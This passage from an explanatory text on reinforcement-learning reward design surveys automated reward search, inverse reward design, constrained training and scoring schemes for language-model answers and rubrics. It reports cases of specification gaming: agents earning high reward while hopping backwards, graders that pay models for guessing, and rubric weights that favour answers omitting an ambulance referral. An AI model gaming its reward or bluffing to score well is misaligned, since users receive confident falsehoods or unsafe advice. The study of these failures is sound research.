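Some goals have no existing measure to guide the search for a reward. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), Ma, Subramanian and colleagues tried to automate reward design for a racing game in which the agent should win but also drive fairly. They used GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent, as a comparison. Experts in reinforcement learning and game design had spent a long time refining its reward.

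In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions, each a weighted sum of several terms, and chose the weights. A filter selected five for training. Another model then compared the five resulting agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and picked the better agent in each pair. The system ranked the agents from these choices, and one of the researchers wrote comments on the top-ranked agent for use in the next round.

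The researchers tested the final agents in four-lap races from last place against 19 cars that the game controlled. As a rough stand-in for fair driving, they set limits on the time an agent could spend touching other cars or off the track. The limits were the worst values among five GT Sophy agents, which guaranteed that GT Sophy itself would pass. They ran each version of the search ten times:

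| Search | Final agents within the limits | Final agents that beat GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, comments from a person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, comments from a person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten rewards per round, comments from a model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The third row differs from the first only in who wrote the comments. Without a person writing them, the search could still produce an excellent agent, but seven times out of ten the final agent broke the limits on contact or leaving the track. Comparing agents was less of a problem. The model agreed with human judges 74% of the time, and the judges agreed with one another 79% of the time. When the model had only video, its agreement with the judges fell to 63%.

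The filter before training was meant to save work by favouring rewards that matched the model's earlier choices. It probably contributed little, because it became clearly better than guessing only after about 100 comparisons, and each round produced just ten.

The model-written rewards generally covered the same categories as GT Sophy's (progress, collisions, leaving the track and passing), but each defined and weighted them differently. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues found that by adjusting the weights, they could make nearly any generated reward, even one that had led to poor driving, correlate almost perfectly with the best one.

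They then retrained agents with adjusted weights for two of the weaker searches. One improved, while the other finished in better positions but collided more. Two rewards can agree closely on a fixed set of recorded races and still produce different behaviour when agents are trained on them. The language model was now guessing the weights instead of a person. The researchers had taken no special care over how it chose them, and they leave better weight-setting as an open problem.

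The experiment used only one car on one track. GT Sophy takes about ten days to train on that scale of hardware, and each trial run in the search took a fifth as long, so a search with 20 trial runs needs around 40 days of machine time before the final training. When asked, the system also produced agents that drove in reverse or drifted, but there was no score for how well they did it.

### BIRD

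By 2026 there were many such systems, each tested on different tasks with different models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, introduced BIRD, a benchmark that runs them under the same conditions, and used it to compare six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and a search normally trained 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds.

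A method called REvolve, which keeps several groups of promising rewards instead of a single winner, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. The remaining methods, Eureka among them, were hard to tell apart. The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- testing each policy at the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward
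- giving the model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by task success
- letting the model see the last four turns of its conversation

Many of the researchers' ideas made no clear difference. Intuitions about how to revise a reward seem to need as much testing as the reward itself. They combined a few simple choices, trying 24 configurations on four tasks, and the two resulting methods ranked first and second overall. Both methods kept their ranks when the researchers excluded the tasks used for development.

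Improvement slowed over the rounds. The researchers think this is because the rewards are mostly weighted sums, so later rounds mainly tune the coefficients instead of changing what the reward measures. More rounds still helped on hard tasks. When Eureka had a budget of 16 reward functions, writing them all at once or in stages made little difference on seven of ten tasks, but a single round did worst on the other three, which were unsolved.

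They also measured how far each round's best reward was from the one supplied with the task, using a distance that ignores harmless shaping. It is 0 when two rewards favour the same policies and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. Over five rounds on one set of ten tasks, the distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. Rewards closer to the supplied one did not lead to better scores.

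We would expect this from Singh and colleagues' argument that the best reward for a limited learner can differ from the one used to judge it. The supplied rewards are also hand-written and include shaping of their own, so moving away from them does not necessarily make a reward worse.

People who watched the agents found a more serious problem. Among 67 policies for making a humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned at least 75% of the supplied reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed. To check whether training was the only cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable amounts, which showed that the supplied reward itself does not distinguish walking from hopping backwards.

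Only two people rated the videos. Both had co-written the study, though they did not know which method had produced each video. They agreed fairly well on whether a robot had completed its task (rank correlation 0.83) and less well on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). Of the humanoid's 73 naturalness ratings, 70 were the lowest possible. A larger panel might disagree about how natural a robot arm looks, but probably not about the nine humanoid results.

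### Which errors survive automation

An automated search is good at catching the mistake that spoiled many of the Hungry Thirsty rewards, which was overlooking that rewards add up. A language model may also make this mistake and write numbers like P25's, but the agent trained with them would never eat and would perform worse than almost any alternative. The search can therefore reject the numbers without identifying why they are wrong. The designer also doesn't have to settle for the fourth attempt because the hour is up.

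This protection comes from training and testing much more than from the model's skill with numbers. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a model write rewards without this step, even a very detailed description often didn't help. A model's first weights are still guesses, and nobody has shown that they are free of the biases people have when setting weights.

Overfitting remains a problem too, and a larger search may make it worse. Eureka trained every candidate for a task with the same algorithm and settings, and BIRD fixes one algorithm for each set of tasks, so both select rewards that suit a particular algorithm. This is fine for producing one good agent, but if others will reuse the reward, the search would have to test each candidate with several algorithms and in every kind of layout. Booth and colleagues suggest searching for the reward and the algorithm's settings together, instead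 of fixing the reward first.

People still choose the true task measure, and flaws in it matter more when the search is stronger. If the measure gives a high score for hopping backwards, trying 400 rewards instead of four makes it more likely that one of them will teach the agent to hop backwards. A language model can judge the behaviour instead, but its ratings can also be wrong. In BIRD, Claude Opus 5's ratings of poor policies were about as close to the benchmark score as human ratings were, but on the best policies its average error was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. Human judges can also miss failures that don't show on video. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the supplied reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

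## Correcting the numbers, hedging against them, or leaving them out

A designer who revises reward numbers by trial and error ends up with one set and trains the agent as if it were right. Researchers have proposed alternatives that correct the numbers during training, allow for the chance that they are wrong, or reduce how many the designer has to choose. Each alternative requires something else from the designer.

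| Approach | What the designer has to supply | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how much weight each shaping reward deserves | A true reward that the agent already earns or loses fairly often | Events missing from the list, or true rewards that are too rare |
| Treat the written reward as evidence of the goal | A reward that works where the designer tested it | Rewards that were already wrong in testing; heavy computation |
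| Compare the reward with someone's preferences | A ranking of example episodes | Behaviour that the examples don't cover |
| Replace penalties with limits | Events a program can detect, and how often each may happen | Very rare events, or limits that no policy can meet together |
| Leave shaping out | A reliable final outcome and a great deal of simulated play | Success that is out of reach at first, or outcomes that still need weighing |

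### Learning how far to trust a shaping reward

Hu and colleagues keep the designer's shaping reward but let the algorithm learn how much weight to give it. The agent trains on

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a)

where r is the true reward for taking action a in state s, f is the shaping reward and z is the learned weight. With z at 1, the agent gets the shaping reward as written, and with z at 0 it gets none of it. A negative weight turns a penalty into a bonus. The weight can also differ between states. In Doom, it could be high for picking up ammunition when the agent has run out and close to zero when it has plenty.

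Training alternates between two levels. At the lower level, the algorithm holds the weights fixed and improves the policy on r̃, as in ordinary training. At the upper level, it evaluates the new policy only on true reward, and adjusts the weights in the direction that should lead to a policy with a higher true reward.

The upper level is harder to solve because the weights affect the true reward only through the policy. The algorithm has to estimate how a slightly different weight would have changed the policy. Hu and colleagues tried three ways to do this. The first gives the weights to the policy as an extra input, so it responds to them directly. The second traces the effect of the weights through the latest policy update. For example, if a shaping reward has just made the agent push left more often, and pushing left earns less true reward, the weight on that shaping reward goes down.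 The third also traces the effect through all the earlier updates.

They tested these variants on the pole-balancing task with the harmful shaping reward, which penalises straightening the pole. In the version where the agent also chooses how hard to push, the two tracing variants eventually kept the pole up for about 180 of the 200 steps, close to the standard algorithm's result without shaping. The variant with the extra input reached 130, much better than adding the harmful reward directly. The learned weights had become negative, so the agents earned a bonus for straightening the pole. New agents that started with these weights learned much faster, and ended up performing better than agents trained without shaping.

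When Hu and colleagues replaced the state-by-state weights with a single weight for the whole task, the agent learned faster than with any of the three variants, whether the shaping reward was helpful or harmful. In both cases the shaping reward was equally good or bad in every state, so one weight was enough. They then made the shaping reward helpful when the pole leaned right and harmful when it leaned left, and the state-by-state weights did better than the single weight.

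A single weight would correct many scale errors. In the earlier ammunition example, the agent stayed at the ammunition forever because a pickup was worth a tenth of a kill. With γ at 0.99, multiplying the pickup reward by any weight below about 0.58 would make hunting the enemy the better policy.

The method needs a true reward that the designer trusts and that the agent receives often enough. An untrained agent soon drops the pole, so the true reward quickly shows whether the weights are helping. In Doom, an untrained agent rarely scores, so the upper level would have very little reward to learn from, though designers need shaping most in tasks like this.

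Learning the weights also cannot add an event that the designer left out. In the boat race, if the designer had taken the game's points as the true reward, the boat would still have circled, because the weights would have moved towards whatever earned the most points.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Often nobody can write down the true reward, but the reward a designer does write is a clue to the goal they have in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. Her test sites have no lava, so she doesn't think to penalise it, and when the robot later encounters lava it drives straight in.

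Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the places where they test them. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on dirt, grass and lava. If w* stands for the true weights, w̃ for the weights the designer writes and M̃ for the training environment, then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average count of each feature when the robot follows the written reward in M̃, so w* · φ̃ is how good that behaviour really is. The number β is the designer's skill. At 0 she picks rewards at random, and at high values she nearly always picks one that works well.

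The robot sees w̃ and has to work backwards to the true weights. Bayes' rule gives

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability of the weights w. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ̃) over all the reward functions the designer could have written, each with its own φ̃. Dividing by Z(w) corrects for true rewards under which almost any behaviour would score well.

Suppose the engineer can write only two rewards, one that sends the robot along the dirt and one that sends it over the grass. If she dislikes grass, the dirt route is worth 5 to her and the grass route 3. If she doesn't mind grass, both routes are worth 5. With β at 1, she writes the dirt reward with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + e³), or 88%, if she dislikes grass, and 50% if she doesn't mind it. If disliking grass and not minding it were equally likely at first, seeing the dirt reward raises the probability that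 she dislikes grass to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.50), about 64%.

By the same calculation, the robot should be as unsure about lava after reading the reward as it was before. No route in the training environment crosses lava, so every possible weight on lava gives the same φ̃ and the same Z. A literal reading of the reward would have set that weight to zero.

This uncertainty helps only if the robot plans cautiously. If it gives equal probability to lava being worth −10 or +10 per square, the average is zero, and a robot that maximises the average will still take the short cut across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning, which avoids places where the candidate rewards differ widely. Their robots did substantially better than robots that took the written reward literally, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no built-in lava detector. But a cautious robot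 may also take a long way round a new kind of paving that is safe.

The calculation takes a lot of computation because Z covers every reward function the designer might have written, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate Z by sampling some of these reward functions. Alternatively, the robot works out the best behaviour under the written reward in the training environment, treats it as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and infers a reward from those demonstrations.

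*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what the method takes as known: the written reward, the options it was chosen from, and how an agent would behave under each option. Knowing the options is the least realistic assumption, since a designer typing numbers into a file isn't choosing from a list. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) still treats the written reward as an approximation, on the grounds that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly.

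Inverse reward design has a more basic problem when the reward is already wrong in the tests. In the Hungry Thirsty study, five of the 30 submitted reward functions were invalid even in the easiest layout. If one of them made staying at the water the best policy, inverse reward design would treat endless drinking as evidence of what the designer wanted. Lowering β weakens this inference along with every correct one.

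### Designing for one situation at a time

Designers often fix a reward for one situation and break it for another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each situation and then combine the results. Each reward is evidence about the same true weights θ, so the probabilities multiply:

P(θ | all the written rewards) ∝ P(θ) × P(θ̃₁ | θ, M̃₁) × … × P(θ̃_N | θ, M̃_N)

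The rewards can look quite different. If a reward written for a map without grass gives grass a weight of zero, that isn't evidence against a heavy penalty for grass in a reward written for another map.

They compared this with writing one reward for all situations in two studies of people recruited online. In one, 30 people used sliders to set the value of different terrains on five maps. In the other, 60 people set four weights for a robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Designing a separate reward for each situation took 51.4% less time on average. It also led to 69.8% less regret in new situations, where regret is the true reward lost compared with the best possible plan. Part of the reduction in regret could have come from the inference rather than from dividing up the work, so they also applied the inference to the single rewards.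 The single rewards then did better, but the separate designs still had less regret.

Over a wider range of maps, the gains fell to 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. They largely disappeared when every map contained all five terrains, since people then had to balance all five at once anyway. The same happened when each map had only two terrains, which made the task easy either way. With three, seven or nine maps instead of five, the saving in time was not statistically significant.

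The researchers also showed people the path the robot should take. This made the results easy to score, but it left out a large part of the designer's job, which is deciding what the right path is. A designer who isn't sure how close a robot arm should come to someone's head can't just move a slider until the path looks right.

Someone also has to choose the situations, and the ones that expose a bad reward may be the ones nobody thinks of. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have the system suggest them. After each design it keeps a set of candidate true rewards, and it proposes the situation M with the highest expected information:

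information(M) = current uncertainty − expected uncertainty after a design for M

The system learns little from a situation unless the candidates lead to different driving in it. The current reward often fails in situations where the candidates differ in this way.

He and Dragan had 14 robotics experts design rewards for a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other cars and obstacles. The experts worked in rounds, and the next situation was either the most informative one, the most crowded one or a random one. He and Dragan judged the results by seven kinds of violation, such as colliding, leaving the road and stopping. The rewards designed with the most informative situations led to the fewest violations on average. The sample was small, and it was narrow because all the experts came from the researchers' own institution.

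Some of the suggested situations did not look difficult. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. In some of the cases the experts rated worst, the car broke none of the seven rules because it narrowly missed another vehicle, so a test suite that counted collisions would have passed it.

In each round, the system plans a route for every candidate reward in every candidate situation, so 1,000 rewards and 100 situations require 100,000 plans. This is feasible for a simplified car whose movements the computer can calculate directly. It would be infeasible if each plan meant training a policy from scratch, as it would in Doom, and He and Dragan leave this problem open. Their method also needs a simulator and a realistic set of situations to choose from.

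### Checking a reward against preferences

People who struggle to write a reward can often still judge which of two outcomes is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use this to score a reward function before any training. A person ranks some example episodes, the reward function ranks the same episodes by return, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the rankings agree:

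σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's τ and, like it, ranges from −1 to 1.

In one of their examples, a successful car trip returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The list also includes a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, which returns

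0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

The reward function therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, while most people would rank staying parked higher. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

A perfect score can be misleading if the list of examples is short. If the crash returned −91 instead of −50, the gamble would return −0.1 and rank below staying parked, which would raise the coefficient to 1. But the indifference point would be 91/101, so driving would still score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed on 9% of its trips. To catch that, the list would need a gamble with a much smaller chance of a crash.

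The coefficient also doesn't change if the designer multiplies every reward by the same positive number or, when all episodes start in the same way, adds potential-based shaping. This is sensible for checking what a reward function favours, but it means the coefficient can't be used to detect when the numbers are too large for a neural network to learn from.

Muslimani and colleagues tested it with 11 practitioners on Hungry Thirsty. They saw 12 episodes ranked from best to worst and, several times, chose the better of two reward functions. A choice counted as correct if the chosen function trained better agents on average across three algorithms and many settings. Averaging this way guards against reward overfitting.

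| What the practitioners saw | Correct choices | Mental workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| The coefficient as well | 93% | 1.96 |
| The coefficient and a chart of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Just over half of the practitioners did no better than guessing when they had only the reward functions. Three got everything right without help, so the coefficient is most useful to people who don't work out the returns themselves.

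The study's task was easier than real reward design in two ways. Participants chose between finished reward functions instead of writing their own, and the ranking came from the true task measure, which stood in for an expert who makes no mistakes. A real expert would need time to rank the episodes, and mistakes in the ranking would make the coefficient less reliable. In Hungry Thirsty, 12 episodes gave nearly the same results as 1,200, but a game with more ways to go wrong would probably need more than 12.

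### Limits instead of penalties

People often use a penalty as an indirect way to make something happen rarely. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) show how hard it can be to find the right size for the penalty. In a setting meant to resemble video game development, their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time and, 99% of the time each, staying off lava and not running out of energy. For each requirement they tried seven penalties, ranging from a tenth of the scale of the main reward to ten times that scale.

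With only the marker requirement, all seven penalties produced an agent that met it, and several of those agents also performed well. With the lava requirement added, just 2 of the 49 penalty combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and still did well at reaching the goal. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. Low penalties had little effect, and high ones kept the agent from its main task. The trend is clear, although each combination got only one training run, so a few may have failed through bad luck.

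In constrained training, the designer states the limits and the algorithm finds the penalties. The agent should maximise its return J_R(π) subject to

J_k(π) ≤ d_k for every requirement k

where J_k is how often the policy π does the unwanted thing and d_k is how often it may. During training the agent receives

R − λ₁C₁ − λ₂C₂ − …

Here C_k is 1 on steps when the unwanted thing happens and 0 otherwise, and λ_k is its current penalty. After each round of training, the algorithm changes each penalty in proportion to J_k − d_k, without letting it fall below zero. Suppose the limit for lava is 1% of steps. The penalty rises if the agent spends 5% of its steps there and falls if it spends only 0.5%, which lets the agent concentrate on the goal.

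The limit is easier to state because it has a meaning of its own. To set a penalty, the designer has to know how much reward a step in lava is worth, which depends on the size of the other rewards, the discount factor and the map. A limit of 1% means the same thing even if somebody doubles the reward for reaching the goal. Setting a limit also avoids direct importance ratings, which made people insensitive to range in the weighting experiments. This argument rests on what the two numbers mean, not on evidence about how well designers choose them.

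Limits on arbitrary costs lose much of this advantage. Roy and colleagues mention earlier researchers who first had to train an agent without constraints to learn what range of costs was normal, and therefore recommend costs that are always 0 or 1, so that each limit is a frequency.

The algorithm needed two further changes to handle several requirements at once. If the agent is slow to discover how to meet one, the penalty for missing it keeps growing until it destabilises training. Roy and colleagues prevent this by making all the weights, including the one on the main reward, add up to 1. But the penalties can then take nearly all of the weight, leaving the agent little reason to work on its main task. So they add success at the main task as another requirement, with a weight that can grow like the others. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) is a recent example of research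 on such methods.

A frequency can still be the wrong thing to limit. In a 500-step episode, a 1% limit allows five steps in lava, which may be enough for the agent to cross a lava stream in every episode. A designer who wants the agent never to cross has to count crossings instead of steps.

Limits on very rare events are harder to enforce. One crash per million kilometres, the standard used earlier for driving, is one crash in about 600 million steps for a car that travels at 60 km/h and acts every tenth of a second. The largest batches that Berner and colleagues used for OpenAI Five had about 3 million steps. A car that crashed at exactly this rate would crash in only one such batch out of 200. The other 199 would contain no crashes, so the algorithm would lower the penalty. Stating this limit is much easier than finding a penalty of 10 million, but the algorithm can't enforce it without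 far more data or a related event that happens more often, such as a near miss.

### Training on wins and losses alone

The remaining option is to drop the shaping rewards and use the extra computing that they were meant to save. Berner and colleagues did this in the small Dota 2 run mentioned earlier. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which a random player has 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games. The agent reached 155, compared with about 100 for a scripted bot that can beat beginners and 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions.

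The agent learned more slowly than with shaping and played the beginning of the game less well. It had learned to coordinate fights near the end, closer to the only reward it received.

The experiment also needed a different discount factor, γ. With the usual effective horizon of 180 seconds, a win 45 minutes away is worth less than a millionth of its full value. Berner and colleagues raised γ to 0.99996, which extends the horizon to about an hour and makes the same win worth about 45% of its full value at the start.

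Nobody knows how much time and computing it would have taken to train a champion-level agent without shaping. Even with shaping, OpenAI Five took ten months and about 770 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations per second). A second agent, trained from scratch with the final settings, took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days. The experiment without shaping stopped far below both agents.

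In Generals.io, two players spread armies across a mostly hidden grid, and each tries to capture the other's base. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent that got 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, even though its practice games lasted about 730 turns on average. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public server and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

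Shaping still helped at first. Straka and colleagues trained four agents with it and four without, each on one processor. After 24 hours the shaped agents led by 150 Elo points on average, which corresponds to winning about 70% of games. After 48 hours the lead had fallen to 90 points, or about 63% of games, and the best agent without shaping was rated above two of the four shaped agents.

Earlier work on a Generals.io bot had concluded that shaping was important. Without it, the agent became too aggressive and easy to exploit. The shaped version won 71.9% of games against the unshaped one, a lead of about 163 Elo points. This is close to the gap that Straka and colleagues found after 24 hours, so the two results may differ mainly in how long the agents trained.

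The final agent trained on about ten times as much play as the agents in this comparison, and Straka and colleagues expect the advantage of shaping to keep shrinking with more training. Their results show that shaping was unnecessary for superhuman play in this game. But they did not train a shaped agent for as long as the final one, so shaping might still have helped.

Much of the saving came from a fast simulator, which can run more than 40 million turns per second on one graphics processor when the moves are random. The Dota 2 games ran at about half normal speed, and the two-month training run needed 51,200 processor cores to play them. An agent that learns on a real robot has no comparable way to make up for a sparse reward.

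Straka and colleagues also had to help their agent reach its first wins. On a normal map the two generals start at least 17 steps apart, and an untrained agent almost never finds the opponent's general. They therefore began training with the generals two to six steps apart and increased the distance each time the agent won at least 60% of its games against a random player.

These distances and the 60% are hand-set numbers too, but mistakes in them do less harm than mistakes in a reward. If the stages are too short or too long, the agent learns slowly or gets stuck. But it still trains on the normal game in the end, and winning is worth the same at every stage.

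Even a reward based only on the final result requires someone to choose a number for each outcome. Straka and colleagues stopped games after 2,048 turns and gave both players 0, halfway between a win and a loss. Ignoring discounting, their agent should then accept a draw whenever its chance of winning is below 50%. This seems natural in a two-player game. For a car, though, the outcomes include arriving, staying parked and crashing, and someone still has to decide how many successful trips are worth one crash.

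## Turning rules into scores for training language models

A language model answering a factual question can be right, be wrong, or say "I don't know", which is like the car staying parked. Whoever sets the scores for these outcomes decides how many right answers make up for a wrong one. For longer responses, developers assign weights to written criteria, and these weights can go wrong in the same ways as the rewards for a game.

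### Marks for right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know"

Most tests give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring rewards guessing and so encourages hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. A model with probability p of being right scores p on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so always answering gives it the best expected score. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 on average.

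These marks would discourage a model from admitting ignorance if they were used as a training reward. Suppose GRPO compares eight attempts at one question: seven wrong answers and one "I don't know". All eight score 0, so the model learns nothing from them. If one of the seven answers had been right by luck, training would have made that answer more likely and "I don't know" less likely.

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract L points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is more than 0 when

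p / (1 − p) > L

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the penalty therefore has to be

L = t / (1 − t)

This is the indifference-point equation from the driving example, with parking worth 0, success 1 and a crash −L. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80% sure gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses an average of 0.2.

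The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a confidence threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would be worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version in *Nature*, has the correct value.

The later version also describes an equivalent scheme that gives 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns this into the scheme with a penalty. The subtraction doesn't change which behavior scores best, because every question gets exactly one response.

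The formula doesn't determine what t should be. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity limit of an elevator. In the preprint, they call a penalty based on real harms ideal but impractical, because it depends on the problem, the application and the users. They would instead state the threshold in each question, even if it is somewhat arbitrary, so that a model can adjust to it. A confidence threshold of 75% is at least easier to interpret than a penalty of 3, like the limit on steps in lava.

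### Evidence that the marks matter

Kalai and colleagues' proposal concerns tests, and they did not train a model under two marking schemes to compare the results. They argue that it would affect training because developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by test scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

Their experiment shows how the marks can make an improvement look like a decline. They had four models from 2025 answer 4,326 factual questions. They then tried a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows the share of questions each model got right and wrong with and without this method. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the reported accuracy and the reported score at a penalty of 1. The last column gives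 the penalty at which both versions would score the same.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.30 |

For GPT-5, the method removed about 30 wrong answers for every 7 right ones it lost. A developer who looks only at accuracy would still reject it for all four models. Adding a penalty of just over half a point per wrong answer would reverse that decision for all four.

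Improving accuracy doesn't remove the incentive to guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some questions are impossible for any model to answer, but that a model can always abstain.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

When Kalai and colleagues stated the marking scheme in the question, all four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still answered too often. Without the consistency check, each model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so it would have scored higher by never answering.

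Smaller models may respond to the wording of the instruction but hardly at all to the threshold in it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

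Moon then fine-tuned one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The fine-tuned model answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 0.3 and 31% at 0.5, though a model that had learned the rule would answer more at the lower threshold. After training on four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. However, telling either version to reply in a few words brought the share it answered at 0.75 back above 90%.

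These were worked examples rather than rewards, and reinforcement learning with a penalty might do better. Moon cites earlier work in which a single model trained on varying penalties responded weakly to them, while models each trained on one fixed penalty did well when that penalty was high. The designer may therefore still have to choose t before training.

A penalty can also teach a model never to answer, just as a large crash penalty can teach a car never to move. When Moon's models had to answer everything, they were right on between 35% and 61% of the questions. With a penalty of 3, even the best of them would have averaged

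0.61 − 0.39 × 3 = −0.56

Unless a model can distinguish the answers that are likely to be right, its best policy under this penalty is to abstain every time. Moon cites a case in which reinforcement learning produced a model that did this. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses more elaborate reward schemes, which depend on the confidence a model reports and are meant to let the designer set the confidence level below which abstaining is better.

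### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall that reports wrong answers separately from refusals. Its hallucination rate is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%.

A model that knows little can have a hallucination rate of zero by refusing every question, and a model that makes few errors can still have a high rate. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model on the test and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right and has the highest net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), 67. It is therefore wrong on about 12%, which is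 more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right, so its hallucination rate is above 50%. The net score penalises a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one, so it favours answering at any confidence above 50%.

These figures don't show why a model guesses. Its training may have rewarded guessing, or the model may be bad at judging its own confidence. Some wrong answers may not be guesses, since a model that answers only when it is 80% sure will still be wrong a fifth of the time. To measure the effect of the marks, a developer would have to train the same model twice, changing only the marks.

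### From labels to weights

Open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, often have no single right answer to check against. Developers can instead write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a second language model, the grader, check the response against them one at a time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes rubrics for open-ended questions and for mathematics, where they can penalise faulty reasoning that leads to the right answer.

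*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts the criteria under four labels. An essential criterion covers a critical fact or safety check, and leaving it out "invalidates the response". An important criterion strongly affects quality, an optional one adds style or depth, and a pitfall describes a common mistake. The instructions ask a language model to write each criterion and give it a weight, so the model has to convert each label into a number, as the Doom designer did.

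*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for combining the weights into a score. Mistakes have negative weights, and the grader's verdict gₖ is 1 if the response meets criterion k, or makes the mistake it describes, and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = [Σ wₖgₖ + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|

The first sum covers the positive weights, the second covers the negative ones, and the sum in the denominator covers both. A response therefore earns points for what it does well and for each mistake it avoids.

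Suppose somebody asks about chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for telling them to call an ambulance (essential), 3 for explaining the possible causes (important), and 1 each for a clear layout, a kind tone and some background (optional). Recommending a prescription drug is a pitfall with a weight of −2. Counting the −2 as 2, the weights add up to 13.

A response that does everything else well but never mentions an ambulance scores (3 + 3 + 2)/13, or 0.62. One that says only "call an ambulance" scores (5 + 2)/13, or 0.54. Training would favour the first response, even though the definition of "essential" makes it invalid.

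The essential criterion here needs a weight above 6, the sum of the other positive weights. If somebody adds three more optional criteria with a weight of 1 each, it needs a weight above 9. Each weight can look reasonable on its own, but lengthening the list shifts the balance, much as splitting an attribute did in the weighting experiments.

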